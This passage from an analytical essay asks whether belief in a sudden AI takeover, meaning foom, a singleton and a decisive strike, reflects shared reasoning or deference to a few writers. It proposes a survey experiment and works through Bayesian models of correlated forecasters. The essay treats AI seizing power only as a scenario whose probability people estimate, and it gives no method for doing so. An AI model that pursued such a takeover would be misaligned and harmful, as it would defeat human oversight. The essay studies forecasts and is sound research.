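Christiano links the beliefs less closely than either of them does, since he thinks an AI takeover could follow a fairly gradual takeoff. His views are good evidence that someone who knows the founding arguments well can take one belief seriously without adopting the whole set. But his published estimates predate the developments of 2026, so they don't show how he responded to them.

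In the record, leading believers have revised some of the three beliefs separately and kept others, but there is no clear case of one giving up all three together. The shared-reasoning explanation predicts that only for someone who abandons the underlying view of intelligence, and none of these believers has. The record is also a poor test of deference, because these are the people others defer to.

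### A study that could separate the explanations

A better test would vary arguments and leaders independently. Researchers could recruit 600 people from AI-safety forums, training programmes and employers, and another 600 computer scientists and forecasters with little connection to the AI-safety community. The first group should include newcomers and people who have been involved for years.

Each person would first give a probability for foom, then for a singleton with and without foom, and then for a strike with and without a singleton. The conditional probabilities would show what each person thinks would follow from a change in one belief. Each person would also give their independent impression separately from their final view.

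The researchers would measure exposure by asking respondents which founding texts they had read and when, with a few invented titles included to catch those who exaggerate. They would also ask each respondent how many of their friends and colleagues expect a sudden takeover, whom they trust most on the subject, and whether they have lived or worked among people in the field.

Within each group of 600, the researchers would randomly assign people to four sets of 150. One set would read a strong argument against foom with no author's name. Another would learn only that a leading believer had lowered their estimate of foom. A third would get both, and the fourth would read something unrelated. The argument and the lower estimate would have to be real, because inventing a change of mind for a named person would mislead participants. If individual changes vary by about 15 points, a comparison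 of two sets would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points.

Two studies offer precedents for testing what changes believers' minds. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. Varying the apparent source in this way can test whether it matters as well as the content. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025), researchers with rival theories about politics and stubbornness registered their plans in advance, then measured how far 6,181 people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. Supporters of the two explanations for the AI beliefs could similarly agree on their predictions before seeing any data.

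| What people receive | Shared reasoning predicts | Social origin predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The argument alone | Foom falls, and the other beliefs fall as far as each person's own conditional answers imply | Little change |
| The leader's estimate alone | Little change in independent impressions | Foom falls most among people who trust that leader, and the other beliefs stay put |
| Both | About the same change as with the argument alone | About the same change as with the estimate alone |

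The shared-reasoning prediction for the argument alone is the most demanding. Suppose Zainab, with her original probabilities, reads the argument and lowers foom from 50% to 30%. Her answers imply that a singleton should fall from 50% to 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. People are using the connections between their beliefs if those beliefs usually move by about the amount their answers imply, but probably aren't if foom falls and the singleton stays at 50%.

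A reasonable person might still lower their final estimate after hearing that a well-informed leader had changed their mind. The table therefore refers to independent impressions, which shouldn't change without a new reason. If those impressions fall too, people may be mistaking trust in others for their own judgement, as at least one respondent to Clarke's survey on deference seems to have done.

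The researchers should repeat the questions three months later to see which changes last, and compare newcomers with long-standing members. The leader might sway newcomers, and the argument experienced members. In that case, people could be taking the set of beliefs on trust when they join and finding reasons for it later, and a survey of experienced members alone would miss how they first came to hold it.

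## Whether a social origin is a reason to doubt a belief

Suppose most people who expect a sudden AI takeover got their beliefs in foom, a singleton and a decisive strike from the same few writers, or from colleagues who already held them. That would explain why they hold all three beliefs, but it wouldn't show that they are wrong. People learn most of what they know from others, including that the Earth goes round the Sun. Getting the beliefs this way could still be a reason for them to be less confident.

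### The genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks use the term *genetic fallacy* for the mistake of judging a belief by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) gives the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her, but her motive doesn't make the position wrong.

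But the origin of a belief can be evidence that it is true. If someone thinks a cat is on the mat because they saw it there in daylight from a few feet away, that is good evidence that the cat is there. It is much harder to show from its origin that a belief is false. As Klement points out, an origin counts against the truth of a belief only if the source is wrong more often than it is right, and few sources are that bad. Even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is right about half the time on yes-or-no questions. Tracing a belief to one shows that the person had no good reason for it, but the belief may still be true.

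A social origin can therefore remove support that a belief seemed to have. How much it removes depends on whether people would have held the belief even if it were false. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the theory that religion is a by-product of our tendency to sense someone behind rustling leaves when no one is there. If the theory is right, people would believe in gods whether or not any existed. Some researchers say the theory has no bearing on whether God exists, but the article suggests they say this only to be polite.

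In *The Genetic Fallacy*, a 2008 essay in the *Sequences*, Yudkowsky argued that people need to consider the source of a belief when the evidence for it isn't clear. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that no longer matters because experiments have confirmed the structure. Yudkowsky advised anyone who starts to distrust a source to doubt everything they learned from it, without assuming the opposite is true, and to be very suspicious if its early suggestions all still seem right. His own readers could apply this advice to foom, since nobody can test a takeover the way chemists tested the structure of benzene.

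### Oxford, Harvard and irrelevant influences

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later realised that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what the words mean, while synthetic truths, such as "some bachelors are bald", also depend on what the world is like. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

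Cohen suggested that it is irrational to keep a belief after realising that a different upbringing would have produced a rival one. A reviewer of his book in the New Left Review objected that few people will call their beliefs irrational just because an opposing case they haven't heard might be equally strong. That objection is fair for someone who has heard only one side, but it doesn't apply to Cohen, who had heard both.

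In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) argued that Cohen's worry is mostly the familiar worry about disagreement. White believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen, and this memory both explains the belief and supports it. Cohen's choice of university explains his belief without supporting it. But White argued that learning about such a cause adds little reason for doubt by itself, and that Cohen should worry because intelligent, well-informed people at Harvard disagree with him. Cohen would have the same reason to worry if he had never thought about his own education.

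Vavova (2016) argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that an irrelevant influence on a belief can be a reason to doubt it even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everybody, nobody would dissent, but anyone who found out would still have a reason for doubt. She regards both disagreement and irrelevant influences as possible evidence of error.

Her main example is an experiment on persuasion. You watch a short video, then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and find the data convincing. The experimenters then reveal that for half the participants, the video contained hidden cues that made them find the data compelling, and they won't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that pets obviously do help and so your video must have had no cues, since a person whose video had them would say the same thing.

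Vavova concludes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments and evidence for it. Cohen had always considered Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers. Since they produced opposite views, one of them was leading its students astray, and he had no independent reason to think it was Harvard, so he should have been less confident in his view. He could have kept it if he had known that Harvard's leading philosopher was a spellbinding speaker and Oxford's was a bore, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely to believe whatever their teacher told them.

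Under Vavova's rule, a person who has no particular reason to suspect an error can keep their beliefs without independently proving their own reliability. White had feared that any requirement for such proof would lead to scepticism about everything, because nobody can independently check all their beliefs at once.

### Hanson on the origin of priors

Hanson has a more demanding argument about *priors*, the probabilities people assign before considering any evidence. Two perfect reasoners with the same evidence can still disagree if their priors differ. Economists usually assume that everyone has the same prior, and Morris (1995) asked why they treat tastes as personal but not probabilities.

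Hanson answers that every prior has an origin, and some origins are plainly bad. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he imagines someone learning that a probe in their brain randomly changed their prior a few minutes ago. They would probably want to reverse the change.

Hanson's main result, which he announced to an online mailing list in *Why Common Priors* (2001), is that two perfect reasoners must have the same priors if they believe the process behind those priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's.

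Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gives the formal version. Suppose Beth has the prior P and Carlos has the prior P′. Let E be an event, such as foom, and let q be what Beth would have believed before finding out which priors they were going to get. Hanson requires q to agree with Beth's prior once she learns who got which:

q(E | Beth has P, Carlos has P′) = P(E)

The same must hold if they get each other's priors:

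q(E | Beth has P′, Carlos has P) = P′(E)

If swapping their priors makes no difference to how likely E is, the two left-hand sides are equal, so P(E) = P′(E).

For example, suppose Beth's prior gives foom a probability of 60% and Carlos's gives it 5%. To keep her prior, Beth has to believe that if their priors had been swapped, the chance of foom would have been 5%. She must think that her prior is high because foom really is likely, and that his doesn't depend on the facts like this. Carlos must think the reverse. If they simply inherited their priors through their genes or copied them from the adults around them, neither has any basis for thinking so. A person can therefore rationally keep a prior that differs from someone else's only if they think a better process produced their own.

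This result is about ideal reasoners and remains contested. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls it "not clearly right", but says that, if right, it strongly supports common priors. Hanson's condition also doesn't specify what people should change if they find they violate it.

Hanson's argument also applies only to priors. If Beth has read a book that Carlos hasn't, they have different information and can disagree without either claiming a better starting point. Much of what people get from a founding text is information, such as facts about neurons or the history of evolution. But readers can also learn from a book to trust a theoretical argument more than past experience, or the reverse. That habit works more like a prior, so Hanson's argument applies best to it.

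### A reader who finds the argument sound

Suppose a friend lent Beth *Superintelligence* when she was nineteen, and it convinced her of all three beliefs. Ten years later, she has studied the main objections and still finds the argument sound.

If White is right, remembering the loan should do little to change Beth's belief. She already knew that many forecasters and AI researchers disagree with her, and she should already have considered how well they understand the question.

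Under Vavova's rule, Beth also has to ask whether the book would have convinced her even if its argument had been bad. She can't answer by checking the argument again, because a reader who had been too easily persuaded would still find it sound. But this possibility should not make her less confident than she was before she read the book. Suppose she thought at first that the argument had a 50% chance of being sound, and that careful readers accept 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. If she is a careful reader, the fact that it convinced her raises the probability that it is sound to 80%. If there is a 50% chance that she would have accepted any well-written case, the probability is only 60%. If she certainly would have, it stays at 50%, so even then she has no reason to think the argument is probably unsound.

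To find out what kind of reader she is, Beth needs evidence that doesn't depend on the argument, such as her own past. She can list other long arguments for startling conclusions that convinced her when she was young, and count how many she still accepts for reasons she can check. If most fail this test, she should trust her reaction to Bostrom less.

She can also check how earlier predictions turned out. Yudkowsky's early forecasts failed badly, but the experts in the 2022 tournament predicted AI's progress in mathematics more accurately than the superforecasters did. The tournament result is some reason to trust people who expect AI to progress quickly, but it is little evidence about whether an AI would attack.

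Earlier writers give Beth better independent support for foom than for the other two beliefs. Good and Vinge expected an intelligence explosion before any of the founding texts existed, but neither predicted a singleton or a decisive strike. If Beth sets aside everything she got from Bostrom and later writers, she still has some reason to expect foom but very little reason to expect a strike.

News about AI is harder to use. Beth can observe for herself that AI does a growing share of AI research. But if she needs Bostrom's argument to connect that fact to a takeover, she can't count the fact as independent support for the belief in a takeover.

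Hanson's test concerns the habits of thought behind Beth's judgement. If she trusts theoretical arguments because she happened to borrow one book before another, she has no reason to think her starting point is better than that of someone who borrowed the other book first, unless she has tried both ways of thinking on questions with known answers and found that hers worked better.

Someone in Beth's position can sometimes predict the influence. Sempere noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates of AI risk. Suppose a student who is about to move there puts the risk at 10% and expects to put it at 30% a year later. On the standard theory, if she trusts her future judgement, her estimate should already be 30%. If she doesn't want to raise it now, she apparently expects something other than good evidence to change her mind. In *Rational Polarization*,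 Dorst argues that predictable shifts of this kind can be rational, but accepts that this means rejecting standard assumptions about how rational people learn. An economics student who expects to leave graduate school more sceptical of foom faces the same problem.

### The same test for sceptics

The sceptics' views also cluster by profession. In Field's survey, academics and people in industry were much more likely than safety researchers to agree that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Cohen's point may apply here too, since someone who had joined a different employer early in their career might now have a different opinion.

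Training could explain some of this. Superforecasters earn their reputation mostly on questions that can be settled within a few years, and on such questions it usually helps to assume that things will stay much as they are. Pinker has spent much of his career studying the mind as a set of specialised mechanisms, so he was likely to be suspicious of a theory that treats intelligence as one general power. Machine-learning researchers work every day with systems that fail in dull ways, and few of them want to think their work is dangerous. None of this shows that they are wrong, but a sceptic who makes that point must also accept that the origins of believers' views don't show that believers are wrong.

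Suppose Carlos is a superforecaster who thinks a sudden takeover is extremely unlikely. Unlike Beth, he has a long record of forecasts that other people have scored. This is the kind of independent evidence that Vavova's rule allows, and he can answer Hanson that he learned his caution from feedback rather than picking it up by chance. But the feedback was mostly about elections, wars and prices. On AI progress, the closest subject with known answers, superforecasters have repeatedly predicted slower progress than occurred. His record therefore gives him a good reason to trust his general judgement, but a weaker reason to trust it on this question.

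Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky is an awkward case for his theory. According to *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, perfect reasoners with a common prior can't "foresee to disagree". If one tells the other that an estimate is too high, the other will take the warning into account, so the first can't expect the revised estimate to still be too high. Hanson and Yudkowsky warned each other for years and could easily predict that neither would give way. This means that at least one of them, and the theory doesn't identify which, either fell short of perfect reasoning or had a different prior from the other man's and no good reason to think his own had the better origin.

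Critics also accuse the AI-safety community of rejecting outside experts as a group. Larsen's advice that superforecasters' opinions on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind looks like an example. Whether the advice is reasonable depends on the reason for it. A believer who dismisses superforecasters because they don't expect foom is reasoning like the person who is sure they were in the lucky half of the experiment. The superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmarks are a fairer reason, because anyone can check them without taking a side on foom.

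Another common reason for discounting outsiders' opinions is that outsiders don't know the arguments. This may be true of many, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project spent weeks on the subject and could state the other side's case well, so a believer would need a different reason to discount their opinions.

Most of the sceptics in that project who answered would have ignored a change of mind among leading safety researchers, whereas the concerned group would have given some weight to a change of mind among superforecasters. The two questions weren't equivalent, because the superforecasters would have to change their minds far more than the safety researchers would. But the answers suggest that believers aren't the only ones who dismiss the other side's experts.

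Beth and Carlos also have no neutral list of experts to consult. AI researchers know the technology, economists know how growth has worked in the past, and historians know how often a new power has overwhelmed its rivals. Choosing which group to consult partly determines the answer.

### What remains of the challenge

The fact that believers learned their views from a community can't by itself settle the argument against them, since sceptics learned theirs from one too. But the challenge still applies to both sides. If the experimenters had used hidden cues to push half the participants towards believing in pet therapy and the other half towards doubting it, all of them would have a reason to be less sure.

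Suppose Carlos read the same book as Beth, also starting from even odds, and rejected its argument. If he is a careful reader, he should think there is a 20% chance that the argument is sound. If there is an even chance that he would have rejected any argument of this kind, he should raise that to 40%. Beth falls from 80% to 60% for the same reason, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 20.

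Beth and Carlos end up near the middle only because they started there. If both had started at 1%, Beth would finish at about 1.5% and Carlos at about 0.7%. The more they doubt their reactions to the book, the more their answers depend on what they assumed before reading it. The two camps in the 2023 project also started from different assumptions about how quickly the world changes.

What remains of the challenge therefore applies mainly to people who are very confident, in either direction. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95%, or at one in a thousand, has to trust their own starting assumptions far more than those of capable people who disagree. They need a reason for that trust other than the disputed argument, and a good record on easier questions is only part of such a reason. People with more moderate estimates need less justification.

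For many people, the right response may be to investigate before changing their estimate. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) describes "gray cases", in which the origin of a belief gives a person reason to re-examine it but not to give it up. Beth's belief in a decisive strike is plausibly such a case, because almost all her support for it comes from the texts that taught it to her.

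More evidence can eventually make a belief's origin irrelevant, as it did for benzene. In the early eighteenth century, most physicists in Britain followed Newton, while many in France followed Descartes, so a student's view of gravity depended heavily on where he grew up. Newton's theory implied that the Earth is slightly flattened at the poles, but leading French astronomers thought it was slightly elongated. In the 1730s French expeditions went to Lapland and Peru to measure the Earth's shape, and their measurements showed that Newton was right. Researchers could similarly settle part of the dispute over foom by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research when the supply of chips stays fixed, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a dominant AI would strike.

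## How many independent forecasters there are

If most people who expect a sudden AI takeover learned to expect it from the same few sources, they could still be right, but fifty of them deserve less weight than fifty people who investigated separately. How much less depends on the *effective number of forecasters*, the number of independent forecasters who would provide as much information as a correlated group. A short formula gives this number when all members of the group are equally correlated.

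### The variance of an average

Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, such as how many months an AI would need to go from human level to superintelligence. Each estimate equals the true value plus an error. The errors have mean zero and the same variance, σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*.

The sum of the errors then has a variance of nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², because there are *n* people and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average:

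σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. The group is worth *m* independent forecasters if the two variances are equal, so

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors (r) | 10 people | 50 people | 1,000 people | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
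| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Averaging forecasts cancels the errors that differ between people, but not the error they all share, however many people are added. The effective number of independent forecasters therefore cannot exceed 1/r.

The result comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which studied sources whose estimation errors follow a joint normal distribution. It found that the upper limits on the precision and value of their information tend to be "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), a follow-up in the same journal, called this result surprising and tried to explain it intuitively. In real groups, some pairs of people are closer than others. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, showed that a group of dependent experts is still equivalent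 to an equal or smaller number of independent ones, though in some cases he could only put bounds on that number.

Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same formula for probability forecasts. His model adds up how far each forecaster has moved the log odds from its starting value, then divides by 1 + (n − 1)r. Suppose the odds start out even, and two well-calibrated forecasters say 70% and 80%. If their errors are independent, the combined forecast should be about 90%, because each has evidence that the other lacks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, it should be about 76%, which is close to a plain average.

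The same rule applies to the earlier example, where the odds of a takeover start at 1 to 1,000 and fifty independent believers raise them to about a trillion to one. If *r* is 0.2, fifty believers raise the odds only to 25 to 1,000, and if *r* is 0.8, to a little over 2 to 1,000.

A single outsider can therefore add more information than many additional members. If *r* is 0.8, a fifty-first member adds about 0.0001 to the effective number of forecasters. An equally reliable outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with the group's adds 1, and should get about 45% of the weight in a combined estimate.

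### Errors and opinions

The *r* in the formula is the correlation between people's errors. It is easily confused with the correlation between their opinions, which can be high simply because they are good at the subject. Two people who are each right five times in six must agree at least two-thirds of the time, even if they have never met and have nothing in common. Their *r* depends on how much one person's answer helps you predict the other's when you already know the truth.

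A survey can't show how many independent forecasters there are when nobody knows the answer to the question being asked. Suppose two groups of fifty people each give an average estimate of 60% for a sudden takeover, with individual answers typically differing from that average by 10 points. Suppose also that there is a best answer, the one a perfect reasoner would give on all the evidence available today.

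In one group, the errors are independent, so the average will usually be within a point or two of the best answer. In the other, everyone has also absorbed the same mistaken assumption, which typically shifts all fifty answers, and therefore the average, by about 20 points in the same direction. In that group *r* is 0.8, and the fifty people count as 1.2 independent forecasters. The spread of answers looks the same in both surveys because the shared error moves every answer together.

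Past forecasts give a little evidence of how independent a group's members are. If they tended to miss in the same direction on questions that now have answers, their errors probably correlate on open questions too. But applying this to a takeover requires assuming that the correlation is similar there, and a takeover is unlike anything in the record.

McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, point out that agreement is evidence for a claim only if there would be less agreement if the claim were false. In their example, 80% of people vote for answer A if A is right, but 70% vote for it even if B is right. A 70% majority for A is then a sign that B is right. Similarly, if safety researchers are mostly people who found the case for expecting a takeover convincing, a large majority of them would expect one whether or not the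 case is right.

Their remedy is to ask people to predict how others will answer, and to favour the answer that is more popular than predicted. Many people wrongly say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect most others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say "no" and expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, even if it loses the vote. The method works if some people have better information and know that others lack it. It would not expose a mistake that everyone makes.

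### Five believers

A Bayesian example shows what the two explanations imply for the weight of a group. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the argument for a sudden takeover is sound. A takeover has a probability of 90% if the argument is sound and 10% if it isn't, so before anyone has examined it the probability is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

In a hypothetical example, a careful person who checks the argument will accept it 90% of the time if it is sound and 30% of the time if it isn't. Five people say they believe it.

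If one of the five checked the argument and the other four deferred to that person, the argument has been checked only once. The probability that it is sound rises from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, and the probability of a takeover rises to 44%.

If all five checked the argument separately, each acceptance triples the odds that it is sound. Together, the five acceptances multiply the odds by 243, so the argument is almost certainly sound and the probability of a takeover is 89%.

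These are the pure social-origin case and the most favourable version of the shared-reasoning case. But people who reason alike may also overlook the same mistakes. Suppose 20% of unsound arguments contain a flaw that nobody in the group can see, perhaps because they all learned the subject from the same books, so every checker accepts those arguments. Each checker still accepts 30% of unsound arguments overall.

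| People who checked and accepted | Blind spots all separate | 20% of unsound arguments fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 65% | 49% |
| 5 | 89% | 44% |
| 20 | 90% | 21% |

Five honest and careful checkers who share a blind spot are worth no more than one. Unanimous agreement among twenty such checkers is a bad sign, because a sound argument would probably have failed to convince at least one of them by accident, whereas an argument with a flaw none of them can see convinces them all.

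That last result depends on the flaw being completely invisible. If the flaw only makes an unsound argument look as good as a sound one, each checker accepts either one 90% of the time, and adding checkers never does harm. But extra checkers can't raise the probability of a takeover above 54%, because they can't tell a sound argument (20% of all cases) from one with the hidden flaw (16%).

When people accept the same argument, their agreement is more informative only to the extent that they would have caught different mistakes in it. If a physicist, an economist and a chip designer all accept the argument for foom, their agreement is probably stronger evidence than that of three people who learned to evaluate arguments from the *Sequences*, even if those three spent longer on it.

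### Gurus, followers and chickens

Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether people who follow someone else's opinion add any weight to it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a novice should do when experts disagree and one side is much larger. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers always give the same answers as the guru, so they are exactly as reliable as he is, but the novice learns nothing more from hearing them.

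He proved it with Bayes' rule. Suppose Farah believes a claim *H*, and then Gita says that she believes it too. Together, their beliefs change the odds of *H* by a factor of

[P(Farah believes | H) / P(Farah believes | not H)] × [P(Gita believes | Farah believes, H) / P(Gita believes | Farah believes, not H)]

If Gita always copies Farah, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Gita's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if she copies only some of Farah's beliefs but is equally likely to copy true and false ones. Goldman called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Gita's agreement adds evidence only if she is better than chance at noticing when Farah is wrong. If she follows Farah 80% of the time when Farah is right and 40% of the time when Farah is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that Farah is right.

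Goldman thought people could add weight to a belief without reaching it separately. Gita could listen to Farah's reasons, look for objections Farah had missed, answer them and then agree. This matters for the three beliefs about AI, since hardly anyone arrived at them without the founding texts. Someone who has read Bostrom while seriously trying to refute him can still be a partly independent forecaster.

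The logician John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices may assume experts are independent when they have no information either way. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person. Goldman's view is the better default for forecasts of an AI takeover.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepted that following the larger number is often a bad idea but rejected Goldman's general principle. He argued that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. The algebra is correct for a follower who can't discriminate, so the remaining dispute is over how many real followers are like that. People usually have some reason for choosing one guru over another.

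Jennifer Lackey developed that thought in 2013. Zach Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* that she distinguished followers who parrot a source from those who think about whether to trust it. If a student copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam but first considers whether the classmate is good at logic, the copying is some evidence that the classmate is. Lackey concluded that even a completely dependent opinion can carry weight. She agreed that a parroted opinion carries none, but thought this was because parroting is irrational, so no principle about dependence was needed to explain it.

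Lackey is right that choosing a source carefully provides some evidence for what the source says, but that evidence is limited. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Farah is a good judge of AI, in which case she is right 80% of the time, and that otherwise she is right half the time. If a claim is as likely to be true as false before she endorses it, her endorsement alone makes it 65% likely. Suppose people who have assessed her judgement, but not her argument, then start to follow her, and each is twice as likely to do so if she is a good judge. One such follower raises the probability of the claim to 70%, and five raise it to 79%. Even a thousand can't raise it above 80%, because their support is evidence only that Farah is a good judge, and she would still be wrong 20% of the time if she were.

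Barnett defended the older view with a case that involves no copying. Dawn can tell the sex of a chick from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a certain chick is female, and the others say it is male. The chick is equally likely to be either, because one of two equally reliable methods has failed. It makes no difference whether the millions learned their method from each other or each discovered it alone.

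He concluded that the value of agreement depends on whether you could have predicted it. If learning one person's opinion lets you predict another's with certainty, the second adds no evidence. Someone who always adopts the majority view of three friends may be more reliable than any one of them, but their opinion adds nothing if you have already heard from all three. Similarly, if a newcomer takes a forecast from the ten or so people Sam Clarke worried about, it adds nothing once you know what those people think.

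If fifty believers all applied the same argument to the same premises, and the argument left no room for individual judgement, they would count as one forecaster even if they had never met. This is why Barnett's chickens are a problem for anyone who thinks the shared-reasoning explanation makes fifty believers count as fifty. But checking an argument about AI requires judgement, and people doing it can catch different mistakes, so the fifty count for more than one.

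### Why experts make the same mistakes

Opinions can depend on each other without anyone influencing anyone else. In *Independent Opinions?* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann examined this problem for jury theorems, which say that the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if its members are independent and slightly better than chance. Jurors who never speak to each other will still make the same mistake if a false witness misleads them all. Dietrich and Spiekermann argued that opinions are independent only once you take into account every common cause that shaped them, such as evidence, training and circumstances. If those causes are misleading in a fifth of cases, a huge jury will be right about 80% of the time, and adding jurors won't raise that figure.

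In *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), Stephen Broomell and David Budescu, who study judgement and decision-making, modelled experts who combine several cues, as a doctor combines a temperature with a blood test. In their model, the correlation between two experts' judgements depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, whether the experts use different cues, how they weight them, and how consistently they apply those weights. They found that the correlation among the cues was central.

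Suppose two forecasters each average three cues and share none, but any two of the six cues have a correlation of 0.5. Their forecasts will have a correlation of 0.75. With ten cues each, it rises to 0.91, because averaging reduces the effect of whatever is peculiar to each cue. So two people can cite completely different evidence for foom, such as the growth of the human brain and the speed of modern processors, and still not be very independent. This correlation between opinions is harmless if the cues agree because they all reflect the truth, but harmful if they agree because one disputed assumption, such as that intelligence is a single general ability, determines how people read all of them.

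Shared interests can have a similar effect. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who counted the companies' studies would find an impressive consensus. Employees of AI companies and researchers who depend on AI-safety grants have interests of this kind, though these interests don't all favour the same conclusion.

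Asa Palley and Jack Soll (2019) observed that when people share information, averaging their estimates counts the shared part repeatedly, because it is in everyone's estimate, and gives each person's private evidence too little influence. They proposed asking people for both their own estimate and what they think the average estimate will be.

Suppose everyone has read a book that suggests a takeoff would last 4 months. Each person also has private evidence, which varies but is right on average, and the true answer is 20 months. They give the book and their own evidence equal weight, so their average estimate is 12 months. When they predict the average estimate, they know everyone else has read the book too, but their best guess about other people's evidence is their own estimate. Their average prediction is therefore (4 + 12) / 2, or 8 months.

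The estimates average 12 months, 4 months more than the predictions, which shows that the private evidence points to a longer takeoff than the book does. The simplest version of Palley and Soll's correction adds another 4 months, giving 16. If you also know that people gave half the weight to their own evidence, doubling the correction gives 20. A larger sample that wasn't asked for predictions would still have given 12 months.

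### Collecting reasons with the numbers

People's probabilities alone reveal very little about how much evidence they share. *Collective Intelligence in Science* (Osipov and Osipov, 2026) gives an example with three possible explanations, all equally likely initially. One expert has ruled out the second explanation and another has ruled out the third, so each gives the first a probability of one half. Together, they know that the first is right. If both had ruled out the second instead, each would still give the first a probability of one half, but so would their combined evidence.

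The obvious solution is to ask forecasters for their reasons. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) works out how much this should help in theory. In its model, each forecaster has several pieces of evidence, some of which other forecasters also have. A probability shows only the combined effect of a forecaster's evidence. If forecasters give their reasons, a reader can see which pieces they share and count each piece only once.

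Sharing reasons as well as probabilities can make a group equivalent to many more independent forecasters. Suppose half of each person's evidence comes from a book that all fifty have read, and the other half is known only to that person. If they report only probabilities, *r* is 0.5 and the group is equivalent to about two forecasters. If they also give reasons, a reader can count the book once and add the fifty private pieces, so the group is equivalent to 0.5 + 50 × 0.5 = 25.5 forecasters.

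The gain is much smaller if each later forecaster has less to add because most of their evidence has already come up. In the least favourable case that Srinivasan and colleagues considered, again with *r* at 0.5, five people count as 1.9 independent forecasters if they give reasons and 1.7 if they don't. Fifty people count as about two either way. Reasons make no difference if *r* is exactly 0, because there is nothing to discount, or exactly 1, because later forecasters have nothing to add.

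Asking people for their reasons could show whether shared reasoning or shared social origin better explains their agreement. Fifty members of the AI-safety community who all cite *Superintelligence* would be a valuable group if each added something of their own, but they would count as only one or two independent forecasters if their reasons were different summaries of the same chapters.

People may not bother to write out their reasons, so Srinivasan and colleagues also designed a payment scheme. A supervisor ignores any forecast without an explanation, and each expert earns more the more they improve the supervisor's own forecast. The scheme requires knowing the outcome, which nobody will know about a takeover for a long time, if ever. To avoid this problem, Osipov and Osipov suggested a play-money betting market with a chat room. When trading ends, a random draw decides the outcome, with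 a probability equal to the final price. Traders profit by persuading others, and in theory they end up doing this by sharing what they really know. Both proposals are mathematical, and neither would remove a blind spot that everyone in the group has, even if they shared everything they knew.

### One person's three probabilities

The two explanations also have different consequences for how likely it is that all three beliefs are true.

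Suppose Hugo gives a 40% chance to the view that intelligence is one general ability that can improve itself. He gives foom, a singleton and a decisive strike a 95% chance each if that view is right and 5% each if it is wrong. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the three are independent once he knows whether the view is right. His overall probability for each is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 5%, or 41%. Lena also gives each belief 41%, but her reasons for the three are unrelated.

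| Probability of... | Hugo: one view behind all three | Lena: three separate reasons |
|---|---|---|
| each belief | 41% | 41% |
| all three together | 34% | 7% |
| none of them | 51% | 21% |

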